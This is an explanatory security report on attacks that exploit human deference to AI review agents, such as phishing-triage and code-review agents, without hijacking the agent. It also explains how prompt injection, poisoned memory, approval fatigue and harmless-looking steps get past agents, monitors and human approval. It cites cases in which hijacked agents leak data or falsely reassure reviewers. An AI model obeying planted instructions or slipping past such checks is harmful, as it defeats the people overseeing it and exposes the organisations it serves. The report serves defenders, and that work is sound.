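# How attackers exploit human deference to AI agents without compromising the agent

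## How people and AI agents share a review, and where the attack enters

An AI agent is an AI system that gathers information, uses software tools, and reaches a verdict or takes an action on someone's behalf. Organisations increasingly have agents review proposed code changes, job applications, security alerts and suspicious emails before a person does. The agent gives its verdict, and the person then decides, or at least should check. This saves a lot of work, but it also gives attackers an opening that requires no break-in. Any agent is likely to regularly miss some kind of harmful item. An attacker who submits an item of that kind gets a clean verdict, and people look less closely at what an agent has already cleared.

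An agent that helps an attack in this way is an unwitting accomplice. It works as designed and follows no instruction from the attacker, but still lets the attack through. In contrast, an agent is compromised when an attacker has gained control of its instructions, memory, tools, model or credentials, for example by prompt injection (planting text that the agent obeys as an instruction).

### One queue of reported emails

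Many companies ask their staff to report suspected phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into giving up a password, paying a false invoice or opening a harmful file. Security analysts work through the queue of reports, most of which turn out to be harmless. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, drew 93 emails at random from those that Microsoft employees had reported, and expert graders found 11 of them malicious. On Microsoft's Defender blog, cristinadagamah (2025), in *Announcing Public Preview*, put the share of false alarms above 90% in most organisations. An analyst without help spends much of the day ruling out harmless emails such as newsletters.

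Microsoft sells an agent that takes over this first reading. According to Microsoft's documentation, it starts when an employee reports an email. It analyses the text, opens links and attachments in a safe environment to see what they do, examines screenshots, checks feeds of known threats, and searches the organisation's other security data for related activity. It then classifies the email as phishing or a false alarm and explains why in plain language. An email the agent judges harmless is a cleared item, and one it judges suspicious is a flagged item.

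Bono reproduces the agent's written explanation for clearing one email. The agent found that the sender's domain, branding and unsubscribe options all fitted a professional newsletter. It also noticed that the sender had never written before and that the domain had no known reputation, but it set both facts aside because everything else looked legitimate. An experienced analyst might well reason the same way, but the verdict depends on the agent finding no signs of harm, so it would write much the same explanation for a harmful email with none of the signs it can detect.

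An agent can make two kinds of error. It can clear a harmful item, which is a missed attack (a false negative), or flag a harmless one, which is a false alarm (a false positive). *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) explains that, in alerting systems generally, the person and machine together can also make these errors. The miss rate is the share of harmful items wrongly judged harmless. It matters whether this refers to the agent alone or to the agent and reviewer together, because an agent may miss a fifth of all attacks while the two together miss far fewer, or almost as many. False alarms mostly waste time, but missed attacks can do much more harm, which is why Bono's experiment gave analysts four points towards their pay for catching a malicious email and only one for correctly passing a harmless one.

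### Three ways to divide the work

In the advisory arrangement, the agent and a person both judge every item. The analyst opens each reported email, sees the agent's verdict and reasons next to the evidence, and decides. The analyst usually sees the verdict before forming their own, and people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it first. Psychologists call this anchoring, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among the obstacles to human oversight.

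In the filter arrangement, people see only the flagged items, and the system closes cleared items without human review. Microsoft's agent ordinarily works this way, resolving false alarms itself and leaving malicious emails open for an analyst. Microsoft has begun to extend the agent from emails to alerts about cloud services and user accounts. The explanation for a closed email stays on file, and an analyst who disagrees can change the verdict, but analysts don't normally look at it. Bono recommends the arrangement, partly because the analysts in his experiment checked cleared emails less diligently anyway. It may make economic sense, but it also means that even careful analysts won't catch an attack the agent misses. The organisation defers to the agent when it switches the filter on, and that decision covers every later email.

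In the approval arrangement, the agent proposes an action and a person approves it before it takes effect. In the email queue, after a malicious verdict, another part of Microsoft's software looks for similar messages and suggests remedies. By default, a member of the security team must approve these remedies, and Microsoft gives deleting emails as an example. Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* describes how administrators can now let certain remedies run automatically. Even careful review of the proposed deletions won't reveal attacks the agent missed, because clearing an email doesn't trigger a proposed deletion. Approval can stop a missed attack when the action itself lets the harmful item in. For example, if an agent checks a supplier's invoice and prepares the payment, the person who approves the payment has the last chance to stop a fraud.

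Programmers know the approval arrangement best. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission before many of its actions. Users approved 97% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company has since made an automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. Most of the requests were presumably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Still, Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to them.

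Labels from the literature on oversight fit these arrangements only loosely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Advisory and approval arrangements both put the person in the loop. A filter arrangement looks like oversight on the loop, but the agent picks the exceptions. The items it clears get over-the-loop oversight at best. In judging whether a process is secure, the label matters less than what the person can see and do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check, or lacks the authority to stop anything.

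### Automation bias

Deference means accepting the agent's verdict with less checking than the reviewer would have done alone, and it may be justified. Automation bias is the tendency to defer too much, by giving a machine's output too much weight against other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term in nearly the same way, as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues that stresses effort, in which people use the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

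Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on automated aids for pilots and other operators, distinguishes two kinds of human error that the bias leads to. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it. For example, an analyst skims an email because the agent has not flagged it, and misses a forged sender address they would otherwise have spotted. A commission error happens when a person follows a machine's directive or warning without checking it against other information, or even when that information contradicts it. For example, an analyst deletes a genuine invoice because the agent labelled it phishing, although the supplier's earlier emails are in the same mailbox. The attack discussed here works through omission errors.

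AI agents blur this line somewhat. The monitoring aid in Skitka's flight simulations stayed silent when it failed to detect an event, whereas an AI agent that misses an attack produces a paragraph arguing that the email is harmless. The reviewer then misses a problem, as in an omission error, but has also followed wrong advice. Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, which Alberdi and colleagues take up, fits these mixed cases better. Compliance is acting because the system gives a warning, and reliance is taking no action because the system indicates that things are fine. A reviewer who accepts a wrong clearance relies on the agent, whether the agent stayed silent or gave a well-written argument.

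Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is a modest demand. In one of Skitka's experiments, teaching people about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is probably because someone who doubts a particular warning can check it, while someone worried about missed attacks has to choose what to check from all the cleared items.

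### Why deference is usually reasonable

Suppose a queue holds 1,000 reported emails, 10 of them harmful. The agent flags 8 of the harmful emails and 2 harmless ones, and clears the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Cleared | 2 | 988 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 990 emails the agent cleared, 2 are harmful, or one in 495, compared with one in 100 across the whole queue and four in five among the flagged emails. At about a minute per email, roughly the pace of the analysts in Bono's experiment, a reviewer can find 8 attacks in the flagged pile in 10 minutes but would need 16.5 hours to check the cleared pile, which contains only 2. A reviewer who approves every cleared email without opening it will be right 988 times out of 990.

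The agent in this example catches 80% of harmful emails, and 80% of what it flags is harmful. Bono reports that both figures are close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples. But the share of harmful emails is much lower here than in his sample, so a cleared email is less likely to be harmful. With 120 harmful emails in 1,000, near the rate he found, an agent with the same two percentages would miss 24 and clear 880 emails in all, so about one cleared email in 37 would be harmful. To know how far to trust a clearance, a team needs the share of harmful emails in its own queue as well as the vendor's accuracy figures.

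Alberdi and colleagues call this sort of trust "normative reliance", meaning that it fits a correct, rational way of deciding. They studied radiologists who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas, and describe two ways such reliance can still lead to misses. Radiologists learn, correctly, that an unmarked area probably contains no cancer, so they search unmarked areas less thoroughly. Because the clinic can handle only so many recalls, they may also start to require stronger signs before calling a patient back when the software has marked nothing. Both habits can reduce total errors while causing a radiologist to miss particular cancers they would have found without the software. Skitka's volunteers likewise did better overall with an aid, even though they missed more of the events it failed to flag.

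This is why Alberdi and colleagues dislike the word "complacency", which implies that the operator is at fault and that better training is the cure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a reviewer who skims as weighing the effort of careful review against its benefit, and the supply of human judgement does not grow when agents produce more to review. If analysts had to read all 990 cleared emails as if the agent did not exist, there would be no reason to have the agent.

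The one-in-495 figure, however, is an average over an ordinary queue. It holds only while harmful emails keep arriving in roughly the mix that produced it, and an attacker can change that mix.

### The attack in four steps

1. The agent has a blind spot, a kind of harmful item that it misses regularly and not by chance. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found a weakness of this sort in AI models that audit program code. False notes saying that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false notes saying that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. The models tended to check alarms and to take reassurance on trust.

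2. The attacker's item falls into the blind spot. The attacker may know of the weakness or may only have guessed at it, and needs no access to the agent beyond the ordinary channel through which items arrive. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that attacks on delegated authority "need not compromise the agent itself", and gives the example of benign-looking activity that leads an automated system to downgrade an alert.

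3. The agent clears the item in good faith. Nobody has tampered with it, and its explanation is a fair account of what it looked for and did not find.

4. The reviewer defers. In an advisory arrangement the analyst glances at the email and agrees. In a filter arrangement the system closes the case and there is no glance. Where a person must approve a payment or a code change that the agent has checked, the person approves it.

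Accidents follow the same course. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a medical version in which an AI model with a narrow task leaves out a dangerous finding that it would otherwise have reported. Research on automation bias predicts that the clinician will not catch the omission. The agent's weakness, its clearance and the human's deference are all present. An attack differs only in the second step, where someone deliberately places the item in the agent's blind spot.

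That difference invalidates the arithmetic. Suppose both missed emails in the queue of 1,000 were of a single kind that the agent never recognises. If an attacker sends ten more of that kind and employees report them, the agent clears all ten. The cleared pile grows to 1,000 emails, 12 of them harmful, or about one in 83. The reviewers' trust suited a risk of one in 495, but the risk is now about six times as high, and the verdicts on their screens look the same as they did the week before.

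## Telling an unwitting accomplice from a compromised agent

When a harmful email gets past both the agent and the analysts, the security team must find out whether someone took over the agent, because the repair depends on it. If an attacker compromised the agent, the team can delete the planted text, erase the agent's memory and change its passwords, and the agent should then work properly. If the agent has a blind spot instead, these steps won't fix it, and the agent will approve the next email of the same kind. The team will also be less worried about the agent than before.

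Four questions settle most cases:

1. Did the agent obey anyone other than its operator?
2. Did an attacker alter its model, memory, tools or credentials?
3. Would a clean copy of the agent give the same verdict on the same item?
4. Would the attack have failed if the reviewer had judged alone?

For an unwitting accomplice the answers are no, no, yes and yes.

### Answering the questions

An agent that follows instructions from someone other than its operator, the organisation that runs it and sets its task, often does things the task doesn't call for. An agent that screens emails for phishing might forward an email it only had to classify, or skip a check it normally runs, and its log of tool use will show this. The log is less helpful if the planted instruction was only to judge the item safe. The investigator then has to read the item itself, including parts that don't appear on screen.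 *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes several ways to hide commands where agents read them and people do not. The agent's own explanation won't establish whether it was compromised, since an agent that obeyed a hidden command can still write an ordinary-looking justification.

To check for tampering, the investigator compares the agent's model version, stored memory, tools and access rights with a record of how they should be. An attacker can do lasting damage to these without touching the item under investigation. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's first catalogue of how agents fail, gives the example of a planted memory that makes an agent send an outsider a copy of whatever it emails. The requests the agent handles afterwards may be innocent. Deliberate changes by the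 operator or vendor don't count as tampering. If an update left the agent worse at spotting forged invoices, the team has a new weakness, but nobody has taken over the agent.

A clean copy has the same model and the same operator instructions, but an empty memory, freshly installed tools and new credentials. If it also clears the item, the weakness probably lies in the agent as designed. AI models don't always give the same answer twice, so the investigator should run the item several times. If an agent randomly misses a certain email one time in five, its chance of missing that email ten times in a row is about one in ten million, so ten misses out of ten are very unlikely to be bad luck.

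The clean copy can mislead in two situations. First, if the item contains a hidden instruction, the copy will read it and may obey it too, so the investigator should look for planted instructions before running the copy. Second, if somebody tampered with the model before the vendor shipped it, every fresh copy has the same flaw. A model from another company is then a better comparison, although models from different companies can share weaknesses, as the invented package names discussed below show.

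The hardest question to answer afterward is whether a reviewer would have caught the email without the agent's clearance, because everyone involved now knows it was harmful. A team can test this by mixing the email into the ordinary work of several analysts who know neither the agent's verdict nor the outcome. If eight out of ten catch it, the agent's clearance is probably why the attack succeeded. If only one does, the attack would most likely have succeeded without any agent, and reducing deference won't do much to prevent similar attacks. In a filter arrangement, no reviewer saw the email, so the test shows whether one would have caught it if it had gotten through.

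The comparison must also account for workload. Without the agent, the analysts in the earlier example would face all 1,000 emails instead of 10, and a tired analyst on the 900th might miss the attack too. Testing ten fresh analysts on a short batch each will overstate how well human review would have worked.

### How the answers differ between attacks

| | Did the agent obey an outsider? | Did an attacker alter it? | Would a clean copy give the same verdict? | Would the reviewer alone have stopped it? |
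|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot attack | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Not necessarily | Often, while the planted text is still in the item | Often |
| Poisoned memory | Often, through the planted entry | Yes | Usually not | Often |
| Theft of the reviewer's account | No | No | Yes | No, the thief decides in the reviewer's place |
| Confused deputy | No, it served an authorised user | No | Yes, it would act the same way | Often nobody reviews the action |

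A stolen reviewer account can look just like deference in the records, because both can leave an approval under the reviewer's name a few seconds after the agent's verdict. The thief may even have overruled a correct flag from the agent. Login records and a conversation with the reviewer will usually show whether the account was stolen. If it was, no change to the agent would have prevented the approval.

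Prompt injection and a blind spot are easy to confuse because both can leave the agent's memory and tools untouched, and a clean copy of the agent may repeat the error in either case. An investigator can tell them apart by removing the text addressed to the agent and running the item again. If the agent now flags the item, the planted instruction caused the agent to clear it. If the agent still clears it, the agent never recognised that kind of item, and removing instructions from future items won't be enough.

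An attack can also fit more than one row. Someone might plant an instruction that makes the agent return a clean verdict, then rely on the reviewer to accept it. In that case the agent is compromised and the reviewer still defers. A team that finds a planted instruction can use the questions about the agent to work out what to repair in it, but should also ask the question about the reviewer to find out whether the review needs repair too.

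### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in the compiler's system directory so that it could save those statistics.

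The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging information there. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Nobody had tampered with the compiler. Hardy points out that its code was correct when written and became wrong when someone added the permission. The compiler held one authority from the user and another from the company, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. Hardy's remedy is a capability, which both identifies a file and grants access to it. A user with no right to change the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

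Like this compiler, an unwitting accomplice is intact but serves someone who means harm or at least causes it. The compiler failed because of a permission, and a better permission system fixed the problem without the compiler having to judge whether anything was harmful. An agent that screens email for phishing has to make that judgement, and it fails when it wrongly clears a malicious email.

The two are most alike when the agent acts as a filter. The sender of a phishing email has no right to close a security case, but the agent does, and the email leads the agent to close it. Hardy's remedy doesn't work here because the agent used the correct authority for its intended purpose, and removing that authority would mean giving up the filter. Tighter permissions can still limit what the agent does beyond closing cases.

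Security writers now use "confused deputy" more broadly. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation on the risks of AI agents, applies the term to an agent with few rights of its own that ends up with a powerful access token and uses it at an attacker's request. Franklin and colleagues apply it to agents tricked by planted text into leaking private data. Such an agent counts as compromised in this report because it has obeyed an outsider, even though it is also a confused deputy.

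### Why monitoring finds nothing wrong

Monitoring for a hijacked agent mostly means looking for unusual behaviour. Sotiropoulos advises watching for drift, unexpected tool use and new communication partners. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published in June 2026, adds checks on agents' identities, on the material that builds up during a session, and on how often an agent asks for approval. These precautions make sense against an attacker who takes control of the agent.

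Checks for a compromised agent have nothing to detect in a blind-spot attack, because the phishing agent investigates the email and closes the case as it always does. Only its conclusion is wrong. Its overall statistics also barely change. In the earlier example, the attacker's ten extra emails raise the share of emails cleared from 99.00% to 99.01%.

Products meant to protect reviewers can have the same gap. On its page *OWASP ASI09*, the security vendor PointGuard AI offers "plan-divergence detection" to expose manipulated explanations before users approve them. This gives it nothing to detect in the phishing agent's case, because the agent's plan doesn't diverge and its explanation is honest.

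A clean monitoring report is therefore weak evidence that a review process is secure. It could even encourage reviewers to defer to the agent. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people whom AI agents tried to deceive, found that security warnings often increased trust in the agent, because people took them as a sign of openness. A reassuring status display might have a similar effect, although the study did not test one. To find a blind-spot attack, the organisation has to look at outcomes, such as whether items the agent cleared later turn out to be harmful. It also needs to have saved the original items and the agent's settings so that it can run the clean copy.

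### The pattern in current taxonomies

Organisations often classify incidents using a published list of attack types, and the label they choose influences what investigators look for. Three recent lists have a category for attacks that exploit a person's trust in an agent, but they differ in whether the category requires someone to have manipulated the agent first.

OWASP, a nonprofit-led community, publishes lists of security risks that many companies use as a baseline. OWASP (2025) released its first list for AI agents on December 9, 2025. The ninth entry, ASI09, is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, describes it as attackers exploiting "user over-trust in agent outputs" to obtain unsafe or fraudulent approvals.

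That description could cover an unwitting accomplice, but the means that Sotiropoulos lists are narrower: deception, emotional manipulation and fake explanations. In his example, the agent is compromised. A poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's verification of a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance worker that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises the entry more loosely, as abusing trust and "authority bias" to get unsafe approvals or sensitive information, which doesn't require a manipulated agent. ASI09 can therefore cover the pattern, but someone who works from the example will look for poisoned memory and, on finding none, may conclude that there was no attack.

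According to the same Microsoft article, an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve. The article attributes this to unclear boundaries, overly broad permissions and loosely governed tools. A blind spot is another cause, since an agent with clear boundaries and narrow permissions can still misjudge an email.

Microsoft's own taxonomy fits better because its definition of "human-in-the-loop bypass" does not require the attacker to control the agent. Bryan and colleagues define the term as exploiting a logical or human flaw in the approval process, either to get around the control or to convince the user to approve something malicious. Their example is a case of approval fatigue. But the definition assumes there is a human check to bypass, and when an agent filters items for human review, the items it clears never reach a human.

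The June 2026 revision added seven categories and drew on a year of tests by Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Human-in-the-loop bypass was the failure the team exploited most consistently. They wore people down with requests, influenced systems that ask for approval only some of the time, and combined small steps, none of which seemed to need review, into harmful results. Microsoft gives no figures for these methods and doesn't mention honest misjudgements by an agent. The tests are good evidence that human approval is a weak point, but they don't show how often attackers could succeed by exploiting an agent's blind spot.

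The original taxonomy includes a similar failure called "insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent", in which an agent asks permission to send an email without stating who will receive it or what it contains, so the user approves a leak. No attacker is involved, and Bryan and colleagues class it as a safety failure rather than a security failure. A blind-spot attack involves an attacker, as their security failures do, but as in this safety failure, nobody has interfered with the agent. Separate safety and security teams could easily each leave such an attack to the other.

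The Google DeepMind paper assumes that the agent has been manipulated. Franklin and colleagues sort what they call traps by the part of an agent's operation they target, and the last category targets the human overseer. They expect attackers to wear reviewers down or to produce harmless-looking technical summaries that a non-expert would authorise. But these traps "commandeer the agent to attack the human user", and they describe the whole area as attacks made through a compromised agent. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* describes the category the same way.

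The evidence for this last category is thin. The Decoder quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper calls traps for human overseers "largely unexplored". The paper's main example is an incident report of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions led AI summarisers to pass on harmful advice.

Human-in-the-loop bypass is the best available label for a blind-spot attack on an advisory or approval arrangement, though ASI09 will do where an organisation already uses the OWASP list. With either label, the incident record should state that nobody manipulated the agent, because most readers will assume someone did. None of the three labels fits an attack on a filter arrangement well, and the answers to the four questions describe the incident better.

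### False evidence that contains no instruction

The boundary between deceiving an agent and compromising it is disputed. For example, a fraudulent invoice may cite a nonexistent purchase order, or a code change may come with a false note about a safety check. Neither contains an instruction to the agent, but either might change its verdict.

Researchers increasingly treat misleading an agent as a separate kind of attack from giving it instructions. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI agents that do security work, separates traps that try to make the agent follow an instruction from those that fabricate evidence or push it towards a wrong hypothesis. Franklin and colleagues have a category for content that corrupts an agent's reasoning "without issuing overt commands", for example by using authoritative language.

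False notes did considerable harm in Liu and Gao's study of code auditing, but tone alone seems to help an attacker less. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) tested agents built on models such as GPT-4o, from 2024, on claims worded hesitantly or confidently. Hesitant wording roughly doubled their errors on true claims, from 6.8% to 14.5%. On false claims, which matter more to a fraudster, the error rate was high either way, at 43.1% with hesitant wording and 45.7% with confident wording.

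There is a reasonable case for calling this compromise. The attacker writes the text for its effect on the machine and gets the same result as with a command. A language model may also be less able than a person to tell evidence from instructions. The research institute AI Now argues that current models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. If so, a definition that depends on whether a sentence is phrased as a statement or a request is fragile, since the two can differ by a couple of words. Microsoft's revised taxonomy also has a separate failure mode for attacks that plant data early in a session to bias the agent's later reasoning, even when no single step looks wrong.

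One argument against calling a deceived agent compromised is that people have always submitted false evidence to reviewers, and reviewing agents exist partly because they do. An accounts clerk fooled by a forged invoice is not under the forger's control. An agent fooled the same way is still doing its operator's task, and it will judge the next invoice as it always has. The usual repairs for a compromised agent would change nothing, because there is no planted memory to delete and no stolen password to replace. And if any misleading content counted as compromise, an exaggerated job application would compromise the agent that screened it.

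Franklin and colleagues want policymakers to draw a different distinction, between "passive adversarial examples", which an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations, and active traps that someone builds to exploit the agent. This could help decide who is liable, but it is less useful to a security team, which often has the content but doesn't know what its author intended. An invoice that an agent misreads by accident may be identical to one that a fraudster designed to be misread.

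An agent fooled by false evidence in the submitted item is harder to call compromised than one fooled by false evidence in a source it trusts. Bryan and colleagues describe an agent that helps with performance reviews by reading feedback from an employee's coworkers. Because the access rights are too loose, an employee can add glowing feedback about themselves. The entries might contain no instructions, but the employee has altered a source that the agent treats as independent.

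A workable test is whether the attacker was entitled to write where they planted the lie. People may write what they like in their own emails and CVs, so an agent that believes a lie there is an unwitting accomplice. Nobody outside the organisation should be able to write to the agent's memory, and the employee was not entitled to add to the coworkers' feedback. A lie planted in either place is tampering, even if it contains no instruction, and the team should treat the agent as compromised until it has cleaned the source. The test won't settle every case. Hundreds of people may be entitled to edit a shared wiki, for instance, but it is still a poor source for an agent to trust.

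Whether the agent is an unwitting accomplice or compromised, it matters whether a human reviewer would catch the deception without relying on the agent. Independent review helps if the reviewer would see through a slanted description that worked on the agent, but not if the reviewer would fall for the same forged purchase order.

### Three documented cases

#### Package names that coding models invent

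Programmers build software largely from ready-made packages downloaded from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). AI models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Anyone can register such a name, upload malware under it and wait for a programmer to follow the recommendation. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

In April 2026, Churilov (2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*) gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. He checked the package names in their answers against the live registries in November. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024, and 104 invented names came from all five models. Newer models have come out since. Looking packages up before recommending them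 might avoid the problem, but Churilov did not test agents that do this.

The models followed no outsider's instructions, and there is no sign that anyone altered them. The 104 shared names are also an unusually good clean-copy test, because they recur across five models from four companies. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials, or overextended the same naming conventions. It is less certain that a programmer working alone would have been safe, because 54 of the names are a single character edit away from a real package, and a typing mistake could produce some of them.

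Unlike in the phishing queue, the model here recommends something rather than checking it. The model's regular weakness is thoroughly documented, but the placing of a harmful item is only partly documented. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, and at least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov does not infer intent from this, because researchers and defenders also reserve names, and whoever uploaded the malware may have chosen the name for another reason. He observed the models producing the names in his tests, but he did not track whether a model recommended the malicious package to a real programmer or whether anyone installed it on that advice.

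At least 23 names that the models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries removed. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which tested small models that run on a user's own computer, found that half of the names they invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. This doesn't contradict the 1%, because Churilov counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it. It does mean that a package's existence is poor evidence that it is safe. But a lookalike package need not be malicious, and neither finding shows that someone watched what the models invent and registered names to match.

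#### Weapon scanners that missed knives

Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to detect weapons on people entering schools, stadiums and other venues. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of making false claims about what the scanners could detect. The complaint said that in October 2022 a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

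The school's entrance is a filter arrangement, in which guards search the people the scanner flags and let everyone else in. Nobody had to persuade a guard to ignore the knife, because the school had already decided to rely on the scanner when it set up the entrance. The scanner isn't an AI agent in the full sense, since it doesn't gather information with tools or explain its verdicts.

The complaint supports three of the four steps. The scanner allegedly had trouble detecting some knives, it let this one through, and the guards did not search the person carrying it. The complaint does not support the fourth step, which would make this a blind-spot attack. The commission's case was about advertising, and it did not allege that the attacker knew of the weakness or chose the knife because of it, so the attacker may simply have carried a knife into school and been lucky.

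Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the scanner, and resetting it would not have helped. People might have done better without it, depending on what the school would have done instead. A thorough bag search would probably have found a seven-inch knife, but a school without a scanner might have searched nobody. The case also shows that deference can rest on bad information. A school that believes a vendor's exaggerated detection claims may reasonably relax its other checks.

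#### Code that hijacks the agent checking it

AI Now showed in 2026 that instructions planted in untrusted code can hijack an AI agent that is checking whether the code is safe. From the outside this looks like the other two cases, because a security check lets in what it was meant to keep out. The first diagnostic question distinguishes it from them, since here the agent obeyed someone other than its operator.

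The human's role also differs. In a blind-spot attack, the harm comes after the agent's verdict, when someone installs the code or approves the change. A hijacked agent can do harm during the check, before a reviewer has any verdict to accept. Running the agent in an isolated environment limits that damage, but it would not help when an agent reads dangerous code, follows no instructions from the attacker, and honestly reports that the code is fine.

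AI Now documents a weakness and an item made to exploit it, in a demonstration by researchers rather than a real attack. It does not document an agent honestly clearing the item or a reviewer deferring to the agent, because the attack needs neither. AI Now also doubts that human approval would be a reliable safeguard, citing automation bias and "prompt fatigue". It offers this as a reason for caution and did not test it on reviewers.

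#### The missing incident

No publicly documented incident shows all four steps together, with an attacker who deliberately used an agent's blind spot and a reviewer who let the item through because the agent had cleared it. Such incidents would be hard to recognise because the agent's logs look normal, the approval carries a reviewer's name, and an organisation that finds the harmful item may blame human error. The attacker's reasoning is even harder to establish. In the package registrations, for example, investigators who have the malware still can't tell from the package alone why someone picked its name. The lack of a complete case is therefore only weak evidence that these attacks are rare, though it doesn't suggest that they are common either.

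## Finding out what the agent misses

A blind-spot attack leaves normal-looking logs, so a team that waits for an incident to reveal the agent's weaknesses may wait a long time. The team can instead give the agent known harmful items and count how many the agent clears. The count depends heavily on which items the team picks, so it helps to know where blind spots usually come from.

### Where blind spots come from

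#### Evidence the agent never retrieves

Suppose someone asks an agent whether a meeting room is free. The agent searches the wrong building's calendar and, because it finds no bookings there, answers that the room is free.

Agents that sort security alerts make similar mistakes. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built ALERT-BENCH, a test in which an agent starts from a single alert and must search recorded network logs before it clears the alert or flags it for an analyst. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles an organisation's alerts.) They drew 1,247 alerts from a replay of four days of activity, and 225 of these alerts belonged to a multi-stage attack. They tested five common ways of organising an agent's work, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed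 70.2%.

One of the five approaches, ReAct, chooses each search based on the previous result. It cleared 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. The empty searches may not have caused all these misses, because attacks that leave few traces may also be harder to recognise. Across the five approaches, the agent had found at least some records in 391 of the 602 misses, so empty searches cannot explain most of them. Still, four of the five approaches retrieved fewer records before clearing an alert than before flagging one, although clearing ends the investigation and flagging brings in a person. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may search better.

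#### Harm visible only when several items are combined

A programmer changes a function so that it returns prices in cents. Another file, which the change doesn't touch, still treats the result as dollars. Each file looks correct by itself, and a reviewer who reads only the change will approve it.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how often code-review agents catch such bugs. They collected 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, and asked agents to review the changes without telling them there was a bug. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Across the models, the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines alone.

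On 800 further changes from two large private repositories at one company, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of these bugs were visible in the change, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Finding the faulty file was rarely the problem, since agents built on six leading models opened it in 95.6% of runs. They commented on it in 80.2% of runs and identified the bug in 56.2%. A log showing that an agent read the right evidence therefore does not prove that the agent understood it.

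An attack can also leave traces across several systems. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the logs of a large technology company and compared detection software with and without links between related people, devices and accounts. With the same number of false alarms allowed, the links raised the detection rate from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed systems, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks visible in one system. An agent that judges one alert at a time, without such links, would be at a similar disadvantage.

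#### Unfamiliar kinds of attack

If a company tunes an agent on its past invoices, the agent may misread the first invoice that arrives in a new electronic format. It has learned what invoices from the old suppliers look like, and nobody has tested it on any others.

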